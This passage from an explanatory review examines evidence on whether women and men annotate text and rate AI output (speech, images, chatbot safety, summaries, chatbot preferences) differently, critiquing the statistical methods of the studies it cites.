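| Certainty of statements (Biester and colleagues) | Mechanical Turk | 493 | 43% |
| InstructGPT (Ouyang and colleagues) | Contractors | 19 of about 40 answered | 44% |
| Word similarity (Biester and colleagues) | Mechanical Turk | 353 | 44% |
| PRISM (Kirk and colleagues) | Prolific | 1,500 | 48% |
| PALMS (Solaiman and Dennison) | Surge AI, a contractor | Not given | 48% |
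| Emotion in headlines (Biester and colleagues) | Acquaintances | 6 | 50% |
| Moral dilemmas, rating solutions (Choi and colleagues) | Prolific | 61 | 54% |
| HPSv3 (Ma and colleagues) | Annotation team with a qualifying test | Not given | 56% |
| Multilingual dialogue (Njifenjou and colleagues) | Mostly direct contact and referrals | 30 | 70% |
| Moral dilemmas, choosing responses (Choi and colleagues) | Supervised participants, mostly in their twenties | 31 | 77% |

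The percentages from Biester and colleagues are shares of women and men only, and exclude the few people who fit neither category.

All of these are counts of people, and people do not all contribute the same number of ratings. Suppose 10 women rate 10 answers each and 10 men rate 40 each. The panel is half women, but women supplied only 20% of the ratings. This can easily happen on a crowdsourcing platform, where workers can do as many tasks as they like. A study would need to publish women's share of the ratings as well as their share of the panel to rule it out.

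The panels in the table are also unlikely to be typical. Researchers who think about gender are more likely both to balance a panel and to report its make-up. Those who notice an embarrassing imbalance may choose not to report it, and those who ask two colleagues for help may not think of them as a panel that needs describing.

Suppose 30 of every 100 panels are half women and the other 70 are a quarter women. The true average share of women is 32.5%. If half of the balanced panels report gender and only a tenth of the unbalanced ones do, the published figures will average 42%. Nobody knows the real reporting rates, so this example shows only that the published figures could be well above the true average.

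### Where is computing's imbalance likely to reach a panel?

The gender imbalance in computing is most likely to affect evaluation when a research team judges its own system. Most of the practitioners in Zhou and colleagues' survey regularly read outputs themselves. Much of this reading happens before a formal evaluation. For example, a team might compare two versions of a chatbot and drop the one that sounds worse, so the crowdworkers who appear in the final paper see only the version the team kept.

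Small panels make this worse. If a laboratory is 25% women and someone picks two members at random, there is a 56% chance that both are men and a 6% chance that both are women. With six people, the chance of an all-male panel is still 18%. Even in a laboratory with equal numbers of women and men, two people picked at random will both be men a quarter of the time.

Studies with two evaluators are easy to find. In *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models*, You, Nikeghbal and Diesner (2026) generated sentences to study gendered language and had two annotators check 200 from each of two datasets, the larger of which contains 25,800 sentences. The annotators answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence labelled feminine was feminine and whether it was grammatical. They gave the same answer at least 96% of the time.

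The annotators' gender probably matters little for a task like this, because anyone who reads English can see whether a sentence contains "she". Using the same two-person method to decide whether a joke is funny or a reply is insulting would be much riskier.

Crowdsourcing platforms and contractors, by contrast, do not recruit their large paid panels from computing departments, and women make up close to half of these panels in published figures. Someone who suspects that men dominate a particular panel needs evidence about that panel, because women's share of computer science degrees does not indicate its makeup.

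Computing's gender imbalance can still affect a study with a gender-balanced panel of raters through the people who run it. They choose the questions, write the instructions and set the entry test. Papers that report their raters' gender rarely report the gender of the people who wrote the guidelines.

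## Do women and men label text differently?

In most labelling tasks researchers have tested, women and men give similar labels on average. The clearest exceptions are judgements of racist posts, which women rated as more offensive than men did in one large study, and judgements of how feminine or masculine a text sounds. A large study found no reliable difference for sexist posts, where one might expect the widest gap, and two smaller datasets had too few annotators to detect a difference.

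All of these results concern text that people wrote. Ratings of AI output are a separate question with separate evidence.

### How do researchers tell a gender gap from chance?

Two groups of people almost never have exactly the same average, so researchers use methods such as the permutation test to find out how large a difference could arise by chance. Suppose three women and three men rate how angry some headlines sound, from 0 to 100. The women's average ratings are 40, 50 and 60, and the men's are 10, 20 and 30, so the gap between the group averages is 30 points. If gender makes no difference, any three of the six people could just as easily have been the women. The researcher shuffles the gender labels among the six, recalculates the gap and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one. By convention, a p-value below 0.05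 counts as statistically significant.

There are 20 ways to pick three people out of six. Two of them, the real grouping and its reverse, give a gap of 30 points, so the p-value is 0.10. The result is not significant even though every woman in the example gave higher ratings than every man. Six people are too few for this test to find a significant gender gap, however large the gap is.

The other common method is mixed-effects regression, which helps when people have rated different items. Suppose three women and one man rate an insulting comment, while one woman and three men rate a mild one. Everybody gives the insult a 4 and the mild comment a 2. The women's average is 3.5 and the men's is 2.5, although nobody disagreed about anything. The regression removes this false gap by treating each rating as a sum:

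rating = overall average + gender difference + comment's offensiveness + rater's strictness + random noise

With the term for the comment, the estimated gender difference (the coefficient) reflects how women and men rate the same comments. The term for the rater accounts for some people being stricter than others, whatever their gender. A model without it treats 50 ratings from one strict woman as if they came from 50 different women. The estimated gap may hardly change, but its p-value will be too small. A permutation test avoids this mistake if the researcher shuffles people and keeps each person's ratings together.

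### Word meaning, sentiment and emotion

Biester and colleagues ran 11 permutation tests, with up to 10,000 shuffles each, on their four datasets, which cover word meaning, sentiment, the certainty of statements and emotions in headlines. There were more tests than datasets because some datasets contained several scores.

Only the test for sentiment was significant (p = 0.021 after correcting for multiple tests). Men more often chose "somewhat positive" or "somewhat negative", while women more often chose neutral or one of the extremes.

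This result is weaker than its p-value suggests. The researchers looked at charts of the answers before testing the feature on which women and men seemed to differ. Any chart will show some chance differences, and testing the most visible one makes a small p-value more likely. The texts were also unusual because the dataset's creator had chosen them to study attitudes to age. The pattern needs testing on new data.

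The results for word pairs are more informative, although neither was significant (p = 0.053 for similarity and 0.79 for relatedness). The dataset was built to include pairs that reflect associations more common among women or among men, which should have made a gap easier to find, and each pair had about 39 annotations. A large gap would probably have shown up, but the similarity result is close enough to the threshold to deserve another look.

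The main data provide very little evidence either way. Men gave scores near zero, meaning they saw no emotion, more often than women did, but there were only six annotators. Biester and colleagues note that one or two people with extreme scoring habits could have produced the pattern.

Women and men can use a scale the same way overall and still disagree about individual texts. To check for this, Biester and colleagues measured how well each annotator agreed with the combined labels of other women, other men and everyone else. None of their 33 comparisons was significant, and neither women nor men agreed reliably better with their own gender than with the other.

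### Offensiveness, politeness and reading comprehension

*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) used Prolific to recruit a sample matching the US population by sex, age and race for the POPQUORN dataset. A group of 262 people rated 1,500 Reddit comments for offensiveness on a scale from 1 to 5. Women's ratings were on average 0.022 of a point lower than men's ratings of the same comments (p = 0.287), equivalent to one woman in 45 giving a rating one point lower.

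Other groups rated the politeness of emails or answered questions about a passage by highlighting the relevant words. The table compares the gender differences with some of the other differences that Pei and Jurgens estimated.

| Comparison | Offensiveness (1 to 5) | Politeness (1 to 5) | Reading score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | −0.022 | −0.042 | −0.031 |
| Black raters, compared with Asian raters | +0.184 | +0.192 | −0.092 |
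| Aged 60–64, compared with 18–25 | +0.309 | +0.249 | +0.002 |
| Graduate degree, compared with high school | +0.052 | −0.135 | +0.060 |

The gender differences in politeness (p = 0.002) and reading (p = 0.017) may not be significant, because the regressions had a term for the item but none for the rater. Each person rated about 50 emails, so treating every rating as an independent opinion greatly overstates the sample size. If raters' individual averages for politeness have a standard deviation of half a point, which is a plausible guess, the p-value for gender with 506 raters would be above 0.3 instead of 0.002.

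The same flaw does not undermine the result for offensiveness, because correcting it would only raise a p-value that is already large. But the estimate is less precise than it looks. Under the same assumption, the data could not rule out a gap of a tenth of a point in either direction.

Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed the offensiveness ratings with terms for both the comment and the rater. No demographic trait, including race and age, had a clear effect of its own. They suggest that the added rater term may explain why their result differs from the original. They also found no clear effect of any annotator trait in a separate dataset, in which 1,385 people judged whether social media comments were hate speech.

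However, Maurer and colleagues searched thousands of possible effects, using a method designed to shrink small or uncertain ones towards zero, so it can miss a modest gender gap. One gender difference remained in the offensiveness data after this shrinkage. The number of people named in a comment (such as "Trump") affected women's and men's ratings differently, so women and men can differ on particular kinds of comment even when the average gap is near zero.

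The small gap in reading scores is weak evidence that women read less accurately. The questions have correct answers, so a real gap would be a difference in accuracy, but the analysis lacked a rater term and the answer key contained errors. Pei and Jurgens checked 50 questions on which people had lost marks and found eight where the key was wrong and the annotators had the right answer.

### Racist posts

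The best evidence that women and men label text differently comes from *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), in which 641 people in the United States rated the same 15 posts. Five posts were racist towards Black people, five were in African American English (a group of dialects common among Black Americans) and five contained swearing.

Women rated the racist posts as more offensive than men did, by 0.32 of a standard deviation, and as more racist, by 0.34. If you picked one woman and one man at random, the woman would have given the higher offensiveness rating about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap. Ratings of the dialect posts and the swearing did not differ significantly by gender.

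The researchers averaged each person's ratings for each type of post, so repeated ratings by the same person do not distort this result. The main weakness is that they used only five racist posts, and others might produce a different gap.

In a follow-up study, Sap and colleagues had 173 people rate 571 posts, and their model included a term for the rater. They found no significant gender difference for any type of post. The two results are compatible, because a study with 173 people would miss a gap of 0.32 standard deviations nearly half the time, even before any correction for multiple tests. But nobody has yet confirmed the gap on a wider set of racist posts.

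Annotators' beliefs predicted their ratings much better than their gender did. People who scored high on a questionnaire about racist beliefs rated the racist posts as less offensive, with a correlation of −0.51. Expressed as a correlation, the gender gap was only 0.16. Women scored higher on empathy and placed less value on the freedom to say offensive things, so attitudes may explain part of the gender gap, but Sap and colleagues did not test this.

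### Sexist and misogynistic posts

*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025) studied labels from EXIST 2024, a competition to build systems that detect sexism. Six people had judged whether each of nearly 7,000 English and Spanish tweets was sexist. Because the researchers analysed the labels in two ways, their study illustrates why the choice of model matters.

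In a simple regression with no terms for the tweet or the annotator, women were slightly but significantly more likely than men to call a tweet sexist (p < 0.001). When the researchers added both terms, the coefficient for gender rose from 0.020 to 0.055 but was no longer significant, because the estimate was far less certain than it had appeared in the simple model. Taken at face value, 0.055 means that if a man has a 40% chance of calling a particular tweet sexist, a similar woman has a chance of about 41%.

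The majority label among women matched the majority label among men for 74% of tweets, which Mohammadi and colleagues interpret as a sign of consistency. This figure is hard to judge without knowing how often two groups of women would match. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which annotators were inconsistent with themselves about 25% of the time, so much of the mismatch between women and men could be ordinary inconsistency.

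Mohammadi and colleagues also attribute about 8% of the variation in labels to demographics, but their published variances do not support this. The 8% is what remains after accounting for tweets, languages and individual annotators, and it matches the random noise assumed in this type of model. It therefore does not measure the influence of gender.

Other datasets on hostility towards women are too small to answer the question. For *Let-Mi* (Mulki and Ghanem, 2021), one man and two women labelled 6,603 replies to women journalists in Lebanon. The two women had an agreement score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect, and the man's scores with them were 0.82 and 0.81. Mulki and Ghanem attribute some of the disagreements to gender, and write that the women were more sensitive to violent threats.

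Three people are too few to show whether that is true. In a panel of three, one person will usually agree least with the others. Even if gender made no difference, the man would have a one-in-three chance of being that person.

*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in several Arabic dialects, has the same limitation. Each of its panels had two men and one woman. In one panel, the share of comments each member labelled sexist ranged from 33% to 55%. When individuals differ this much, one woman's labels cannot show how women in general would label the comments.

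### Gendered style and social meaning

Women and men also differ in how feminine or masculine they find a text's style. For *Feels Feminine to Me* (Chen, Falk and colleagues, 2025), 130 people in the United States rated 510 texts from 1 ("very feminine") to 5 ("very masculine"), with ten people rating each text. Women tended to rate the texts as more feminine than men and non-binary people did. The gap was wider among people who felt confident in their answers.

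The regression had terms for both the text and the rater, so this is stronger evidence than most. The study is also one of the few to report a separate result for non-binary raters, although its panel of 130 probably included few of them. The effect was modest. Raters' demographics and the model's other group-level factors together explained about 3% of the variation in ratings, so gender alone explained at most that much.

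Cercas Curry, De Francisci Morales and Aiello (2026), in *P1SCO*, studied what people see as the social meaning of a comment. They recruited 543 people in the United Kingdom and the United States to label 6,000 comments from Instagram, Reddit and YouTube. Participants could choose any of ten labels that applied, including support, trust, conflict, romance and fun. Men chose an average of 1.83 labels per comment and women 1.70, a difference of about one label for every eight comments.

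Women and men also favoured somewhat different labels. For example, men were more likely to choose "romance" for comments in which women saw knowledge, trust or support. The difference was clear on Reddit and YouTube and weaker on Instagram.

Cercas Curry and colleagues report very small p-values for these differences, but their tests treat roughly 28,000 sets of labels as independent when only 543 people produced them. The size of the effect is a better guide, and their figures imply an association of about 0.05 between gender and choice of label, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The researchers call the effects modest, and the platform a comment came from mattered more than any trait of the annotator.

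### Can the instructions create or hide a gap?

The same people may show a gap under one set of instructions and none under another. In *The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining*, Thorn Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues (2022) had people from four demographic backgrounds label arguments in the same documents under four sets of guidelines. The differences between groups varied widely with the guidelines, and the complexity of the task did not explain this variation.

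This complicates any comparison between the studies above. Mulki and Ghanem gave their annotators detailed definitions of seven kinds of misogyny, which left less room for personal reactions. Sap and colleagues wanted personal reactions and gave no definition of offensiveness. However, they averaged how offensive a post seemed to the annotator with how offensive it could seem to anyone. Women and men might react differently to a post and still agree that somebody would find it offensive, so the averaging may have made the gap look smaller.

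Instructions can also widen a gap. Chen and colleagues found in pilot studies that people were confused about what "feminine" and "masculine" style meant, so the researchers added short lists of typical features and examples to the instructions. They acknowledge that the examples may have influenced some judgements. If women and men used these additions differently, part of the gap would come from the instructions.

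A finding about gender therefore applies only to the task as the researchers set it up. If a team rewrites its definition of sexism or adds examples to its guidelines, an earlier finding of "no difference" may no longer hold.

### The reader's gender and the writer's gender

So far, "gender" has meant the gender of the person labeling a text. The writer's gender can also affect the label, and the two are easy to confuse.

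*Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2026) examined a dataset of 1,001 short descriptions of events in which the writer felt a given emotion, such as disgust or joy. The dataset's creators removed the emotion word and asked five readers to choose the right emotion from a list of seven. Readers chose wrongly 27.8% of the time for descriptions written by men and 23.6% for those written by women.

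Combining the five answers by majority vote lowered the error rates to 23.4% for men's descriptions and 18.2% for women's, but a gap remained. The p-value was 0.001 for individual answers, but that calculation treats five answers about the same description as independent. The p-value of 0.047 for the majority labels is a fairer measure, so the finding is suggestive rather than firm.

Smirnov and colleagues compared the writers, not the readers, so their study does not show whether women or men are better at reading emotions. Men may have described their feelings less explicitly, or readers of both genders may expect less emotion from men. In either case, a panel with equal numbers of women and men could still misread men more often than women.

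Confusing the writer's gender with the annotator's can produce a false finding about annotators. Suppose female and male annotators both misjudge the emotion in 28% of texts by men and 24% of texts by women. If 80% of the texts each group labels are by writers of their own gender, the women's error rate will be 24.8% and the men's 27.2%. A researcher who looked only at the annotators' gender would conclude that women read emotions better. Assigning texts at random prevents this mistake, as does a regression that compares annotators on the same text.

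A complete test would record the gender of both reader and writer and check all four combinations. It could show, for example, whether men understand other men's descriptions better than women do. None of the studies above did this, so the evidence on annotators' gender mostly leaves out the gender of the writers they were judging.

### Which tasks show a gap?

The table sorts the tasks by how strong the evidence is for a difference between women and men who label text.

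| Task | Evidence of a gender gap |
|---|---|
| How feminine or masculine a text sounds | Good, but from one study; the gap is modest |
| How offensive racist posts are | Good for five posts; a smaller study with more posts found no gap |
| The social meaning of a comment | Suggestive; the gap is small and varies by platform |
| Sentiment | Tentative; men may use the "somewhat" categories more |
| Politeness; reading comprehension | Weak; tiny gaps that may come from a flaw in the analysis |
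| Word similarity | Borderline result |
| Offensiveness of general comments; hate speech | No average gap found in panels of hundreds of people |
| Sexism in tweets | No reliable gap found with about 650 annotators |
| Word relatedness; certainty of statements | No gap found in panels of hundreds of people |
| Emotions in headlines; misogyny and sexism in Arabic | Effectively untested, with three to six people per panel |

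No task in the table has an established gap, meaning one that independent teams have found using sound methods. The positive results for racist posts and gendered style are credible, but each needs a replication. The negative results rule out large gaps better than small ones.

In *Everyone's Voice Matters*, Wan, Kim and Kang (2023) trained a language model to predict how much annotators would disagree about a text. Its predictions improved when they added demographic details such as the annotators' gender, ethnicity and education. Because they added these traits together, the improvement could come mostly from traits other than gender, so the result doesn't show how much gender itself matters.

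Many tasks are missing from the table. Humour is one, because the papers on computer-generated jokes that Loakman and colleagues surveyed never reported their evaluators' gender. Most of the larger studies also used English text and annotators from the United States or the United Kingdom. Attitudes to insults, politeness and gender differ between countries, so women and men could label text differently in one country even if they don't in another.

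## Do women and men rate the output of AI systems differently?

Women and men rate some AI output differently, but the gaps are small. Women found AI-generated images somewhat more harmful than men did, and gave synthetic speech slightly lower scores. The gap in safety ratings for chatbot replies is uncertain and seems to depend on ethnicity. Women and men chose the newer of two summarisation systems about equally often. The largest study of chatbot preferences did not test for gender differences.

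### Synthetic speech

Researchers who build speech generators usually play short clips to listeners, who rate the quality of each clip from 1 to 5. A clip's average rating is its mean opinion score. In *MOS-Bias*, Ren, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared women's and men's ratings in BVCC, a collection of clips from speech competitions and a speech-generation toolkit. Of the datasets their software supports, only BVCC records the gender of both speakers and listeners.

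The training portion contains 4,974 clips with 39,365 ratings, 18,226 from men and 21,139 from women. Men's ratings averaged 2.988 and women's 2.886. The gap of 0.102 is equivalent to men rating about one clip in ten a point higher than women did.

The gap between women's and men's ratings was almost the same for male and female voices. Both groups rated female voices about 0.14 higher than male voices, a slightly larger difference than the gap between the groups. That difference may have nothing to do with gender, because the male and female voices could have come from systems of different quality.

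Women's and men's ratings differed most for the lowest-rated speech clips. The gap was 0.167 for clips with an average score between 1 and 2, 0.124 for those between 2 and 3, 0.097 for those between 3 and 4, and 0.030 for the best clips. Ren and colleagues suggest that the gap may be small at the top because raters have little room to differ when almost everyone gives a 4 or a 5. But raters have equally little room near the bottom of the scale, where the gap is widest.

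Women give bad clips lower scores than men do but score good clips nearly the same, so adding a fixed amount to every woman's score would not remove the gap. Women use slightly more of the scale but still place the four quality levels in the same order as men, so the pattern does not suggest that the two groups rank clips differently.

Ren and colleagues tested the overall gap with a t-test, a standard comparison of two averages, and obtained a p-value below one in a quadrillion. Like some of the labelling analyses, the test wrongly treats repeated ratings by one listener as independent.

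For example, if the ratings came from 150 women and 150 men whose personal averages had a standard deviation of half a point, the p-value for a gap of 0.102 would be about 0.08, which is not significant. The actual p-value depends on the number of listeners and how much their rating habits vary. A permutation test that shuffled listeners rather than single ratings would show whether the gap is significant.

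### Did a speech-quality predictor learn men's standards?

Listening tests are slow and expensive, so researchers often train a program to predict the scores. Ren and colleagues trained a widely used design, SSL-MOS, on the clips' average ratings. They compared its predictions for 1,066 new clips with the average ratings from men and from women.

The predictor's mean squared error was 0.372 against men's ratings and 0.430 against women's. This measure squares each error before averaging, so a prediction off by half a point contributes 0.25. Ren and colleagues conclude that averaged labels contain a hidden male standard, which the predictor learns and reproduces.

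The arithmetic does not support this conclusion. Women gave 54% of the training ratings, so the overall average of 2.933 is slightly closer to the women's average than to the men's. Even a predictor that fully adopted men's standards would differ from women's ratings by only an extra 0.102 on average. That would add about 0.01 (0.102 squared) to the error, but the actual difference in error is 0.058.

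Part of the difference is probably due to women's ratings varying more. Their standard deviation was about 1.22, compared with 1.17 for men, which makes their variance about 9% larger. More varied ratings are harder to predict, even for a predictor that treats both groups alike. If the error grew in proportion to the variance, the men's error of 0.372 would become about 0.405, more than halfway to the women's 0.430. This is only a rough guide, because each clip had more female listeners than male (4.25 against 3.6 on average), which should make the women's averages steadier.

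The predictor may also overrate every clip, which would bring its predictions closer to the scores of whichever group rates higher. If women and men differed by the same 0.102 on the new clips, overrating each clip by just under 0.3 of a point would produce the entire difference in error. The average signed error would show this, but squared errors can't because they treat overrating and underrating alike.

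Correlation avoids both problems because it ignores differences in the level and spread of scores. It measures how closely the predictions rise and fall with a group's ratings, with a maximum of 1. The correlation was 0.806 with men's ratings and 0.802 with women's, or 0.901 and 0.888 when the researchers averaged the scores for each speech system's clips. The predictor therefore tracks women's view of which clips are better almost as well as men's.

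Ren and colleagues also built a predictor that takes gender into account. A shared part converts each clip into numerical features. One branch uses these features to predict the clip's overall average rating. A second branch also receives a code, 1 for men or 0 for women, and predicts that group's average. Training reduces the total error of all three predictions (overall, men's and women's), so the shared part learns from every rating.

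| Ratings used as the target | Error of the original predictor | New predictor, overall output | New predictor, output for that gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| All listeners | 0.290 | 0.239 | – |
| Men | 0.372 | 0.335 | 0.332 |
| Women | 0.430 | 0.366 | 0.366 |

The new predictor is clearly more accurate, but most of the gain comes from the changed training, and almost none from predicting each gender separately. Its overall output matches women's ratings as well as its output for women does, and the difference for men is tiny.

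The program may simply benefit from having extra targets to learn from. Training the same design on two random groups of listeners would test this. If the improvement were just as large, gender would not be the reason for it.

Ren and colleagues trained the program by comparing its output for code 1 with men's average ratings and its output for code 0 with women's, so the training linked each code to a gender. They also write that the program discovers gender-specific patterns without explicit demographic labels, but this is true only of its input.

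### AI-generated images

The strongest evidence of a gender gap comes from two papers on images. Both analyse the same ratings, so they count as one piece of evidence. A team at Google recruited 637 people in the United States and the United Kingdom through Prolific, with similar numbers in each of 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity. The resulting dataset, DIVE, covers 1,000 images and the text prompts that produced them.

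*Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) reports average ratings from a study in which each person judged about 50 images on a scale from 0 ("not at all harmful") to 4 ("completely harmful"). They rated separately how harmful they found each image themselves and how harmful they thought other people would find it.

| Question | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| How harmful do you find this? | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
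| How harmful would others find this? | 1.21 | 1.13 | 0.08 |

*Whose View of Safety?*, the other paper, reports slightly higher averages but nearly the same gaps between women and men. It also expresses the gaps as probabilities, after matching raters by age and ethnicity and images by topic. When a woman and a man answered the question about their own reaction, the woman's score was higher 55% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap. For the question about others, the figure was 52%.

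Ethnicity made a slightly larger difference. Black raters gave higher scores than White raters 57% of the time for their own reaction, and 53% of the time for other people's. Age made almost no difference, with raters aged 18 to 27 giving higher scores than those aged 44 and over 50.3% of the time.

The published test for the gender gap compares individual ratings, so it also treats repeated ratings by one person as independent. If raters' personal averages have a standard deviation of 0.7, which is a guess, the gap in their own reactions would remain highly significant, but the gap in their views about others would not (p = 0.15).

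When raters answer the question about others, they predict other people's reactions rather than report their own. One rater wrote that a picture containing red paint "could be seen as violent by some people". The smaller gap for this question strengthens the suspicion that Sap and colleagues hid part of the gender gap for racist posts by averaging the two kinds of answer.

### Did images of women cause the gap?

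Women might have given higher harm scores because so many of the images showed women. The prompts mentioned women and girls nearly twice as often as men and boys, and the sexual images mostly depicted women. To check, Wang and colleagues repeated one of their comparisons without the 350 images that were sexually explicit or related to gender.

That comparison was of how much more harmful people thought an image would be to others than to themselves, not of the harm scores. Men rated harm to others 0.36 higher than harm to themselves, while women rated it about 0.22 higher. In the researchers' weighted analysis, women's difference was 0.155 smaller than men's with all the images included and 0.140 smaller without the 350. Both results were significant.

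Wang and colleagues conclude that images of women did not cause women's higher harm scores. Their check supports this only indirectly. If removing the 350 images had lowered women's answers to both questions by 0.1 and left men's unchanged, the gender gap in harm scores would have shrunk, but the comparison that the researchers repeated would have given the same result.

They write that women's and men's harm scores still differed significantly after the removal, but the effect size they give is for the difference between the two questions. Publishing women's and men's average harm scores for the remaining 650 images would show the gender difference directly.

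### Do women and men object to different images?

A higher average could mean women are stricter about everything or that they object to different images. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, devised an index that helps distinguish these explanations. They divide the agreement within a group by the agreement between that group and everyone else. A value of 1 means members agree with outsiders as much as with each other. They check each value with a permutation test that shuffles raters.

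In DIVE, the index was 1.04 for women and 0.98 for men. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.25 among women and 0.24 between women and men. Women therefore disagreed with each other nearly as much as with men.

Combining gender with ethnicity gave somewhat higher values, including 1.15 for South Asian women, 1.14 for White women and 1.12 for Black women, but none of these remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The highest value, 1.38 for Black raters aged 18 to 27, remained significant. Gender alone is therefore a weak predictor of which of these images a person will find harmful.

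*Whose View of Safety?* also simulated small panels. For each image, it drew five women and five men at random, averaged each group's scores, and checked which averages passed a threshold for "unsafe". It repeated this 100 times and kept the images on which the two groups reached different verdicts at least half the time. In each of three categories (bias, violence and sexual content), women flagged between 9 and 14 images that men rated safe. That is at most 42 of the 1,000 images, and women also flagged most of the images that men did.

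The gap would probably be even smaller on everyday images, most of which nobody would find harmful. The researchers took their images from a competition to make image generators produce harmful pictures, and gave priority to those on which earlier raters had disagreed.

The choice of raters could have had the opposite effect. Everyone in the study had told Prolific that they were willing to see harmful content. If people who find such images especially upsetting tend to refuse, and more of them are women, the gap in the general population would be larger than the one in DIVE.

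### The safety of chatbot replies

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) covers conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into giving an unsafe reply. For one set of 350 conversations, 123 raters in the United States each judged the final reply in every conversation, so women and men saw the same material. They answered 16 questions about each reply, on topics such as harmful content, unfair bias and misinformation, and a single "yes" meant that the rater considered the reply unsafe.

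The researchers then removed 19 people whose work looked careless, for example because they finished suspiciously quickly or gave every conversation the same label. Fourteen of the 19 were men. The panel went from 62 women and 61 men to 57 women and 47 men.

Quality checks, like screening, can therefore change a panel's gender balance and could also change the rating gap. If some of the removed men sincerely thought every reply was safe, removing them made men as a group look stricter. If they were clicking without reading, removing them made the comparison more accurate. Publishing the rating gap with and without these raters would show how much removing them changed it.

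In one conversation, raters differed more by ethnicity than by gender. The user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully says it will be there when the user returns. Among the 104 remaining raters, 61% of the women and 55% of the men called this unsafe, a difference that could easily arise by chance in a panel of this size. So did 70% of the Black raters and 36% of the White raters.

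*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) combined these ratings with those for another 990 conversations, for a total of 1,340 conversations and 252 raters from the United States and India. The paper used a form of mixed-effects regression that has terms for both the rater and the conversation and expresses its results as probabilities.

They estimated an 89% chance that gender had an effect in the direction they found, an 83% chance that the effect was more than negligible, and a 38% chance that it was large. The 89% is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a study with no evidence either way would give 50%. It corresponds roughly to a p-value of 0.22.

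Together, the three probabilities imply a best estimate of about 0.24, with a plausible range from about −0.14 to 0.62. On this scale, the researchers called 0.05 negligible and 0.30 large. The data are therefore compatible with a large gap, no gap or a small gap in the opposite direction, so reporting "no gender difference" would be as misleading as reporting that one exists.

The results are more striking when gender is combined with ethnicity. South Asian women were more likely than White raters of either gender to give an answer other than "safe". East Asian women were less likely than White men to call a reply unsafe, with an estimate 53.5% lower. White women reported more risks than White men did. Averaging across all women would partly cancel these differences, so an average gender gap near zero could hide real gaps within ethnic groups.

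The results for these combinations call for caution because some of the groups were small. Only 24 raters, women and men together, were in the researchers' "Asian" category, which did not include the 46 South Asian raters. A few unusually strict or lenient raters could shift the results for a group of that size.

Overall, the combinations also explained little more of the variation in ratings. The raters' demographics and the stage of data collection explained 28.1% of it without the combinations and 29.7% with them. This small increase does not mean that every estimated difference between groups is reliable.

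Homan and colleagues found a clearer effect of age, with a 94% chance that it was large. Its direction is uncertain because older raters gave fewer "safe" answers according to the paper's text, but fewer "unsafe" ones according to a chart caption.

### Which summary is better?

Developers ask people to judge the usefulness of AI output as well as its harm, but there is less evidence on gender differences in judgments of usefulness. Jørgensen and Søgaard (2021), in *Evaluation of Summarization Systems across Gender, Age, and Race*, asked Mechanical Turk workers to choose between two short summaries of a Wikipedia biography. One came from TextRank, a simple method from 2004, and the other from MatchSum, a 2020 system that scored much better on standard tests. Both systems select sentences from the original text.

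| Raters | Chose TextRank (2004) | Chose MatchSum (2020) | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women aged 30 and over | 37.9% | 56.5% | 5.6% |
| Women under 30 | 48.1% | 45.4% | 6.5% |
| Men aged 30 and over | 39.7% | 51.1% | 9.2% |
| Men under 30 | 39.6% | 53.1% | 7.3% |

Jørgensen and Søgaard emphasise that women under 30 were the only one of these four groups to prefer the older system, and report a p-value below 0.01. But these women preferred it by only 48.1% to 45.4%. The study collected 1,994 choices, and the published shares of women and younger raters suggest that women under 30 made about 300 of them. With so few choices, a lead that small could easily be chance.

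The data do suggest that younger women liked the newer system less than other people did. But this result needs to be replicated, because the researchers compared many combinations of gender, age and race, and one worker could make several choices.

Overall, women and men chose the newer system at nearly the same rate, about 52% after adjusting for age. Older women's stronger preference for it offset younger women's weaker preference. As with chatbot safety, comparing all women with all men can hide a difference that appears only in part of the panel.

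Jørgensen and Søgaard looked for features of the summaries that predicted people's choices. TextRank included the first sentence of the biography about twice as often as MatchSum, and younger women tended to favour summaries that contained it. They also favoured TextRank summaries with negative statements, such as that something did not happen. If this is right, younger women preferred summaries that introduced their subject properly, and were not rejecting modern technology.

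The researchers also tested MatchSum without asking for ratings. They had people pick the three most important sentences in each biography, then measured how many words those selections shared with the system's summary. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was 0.407 for women's selections and 0.417 for men's. A second measure, which takes word order into account, was 0.326 for both.

Race made a larger difference than gender. On the first measure, the overlap was 0.436 for White men, 0.418 for White women, 0.371 for other women and 0.347 for other men. The system matched White men's selections best and other men's worst, which does not fit a simple explanation that men's preferences dominate.

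### Preferences between chatbots

The largest recent study of chatbot preferences cannot show whether women's and men's preferences differ. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) introduces HUMAINE, a ranking of 28 language models based on the judgments of 23,404 people in the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models. After at least three exchanges, they picked the better model overall and compared the two on task performance, communication style, fluidity, and trust and safety.

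The researchers recruited people by country, age, ethnicity and political affiliation. Their statistical model adjusts for age, ethnicity and politics but has no term for gender, which they mention only as a possible addition in future work.

Age produced the largest differences. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. For example, one model from the French company Mistral ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among British people aged 55 and over.

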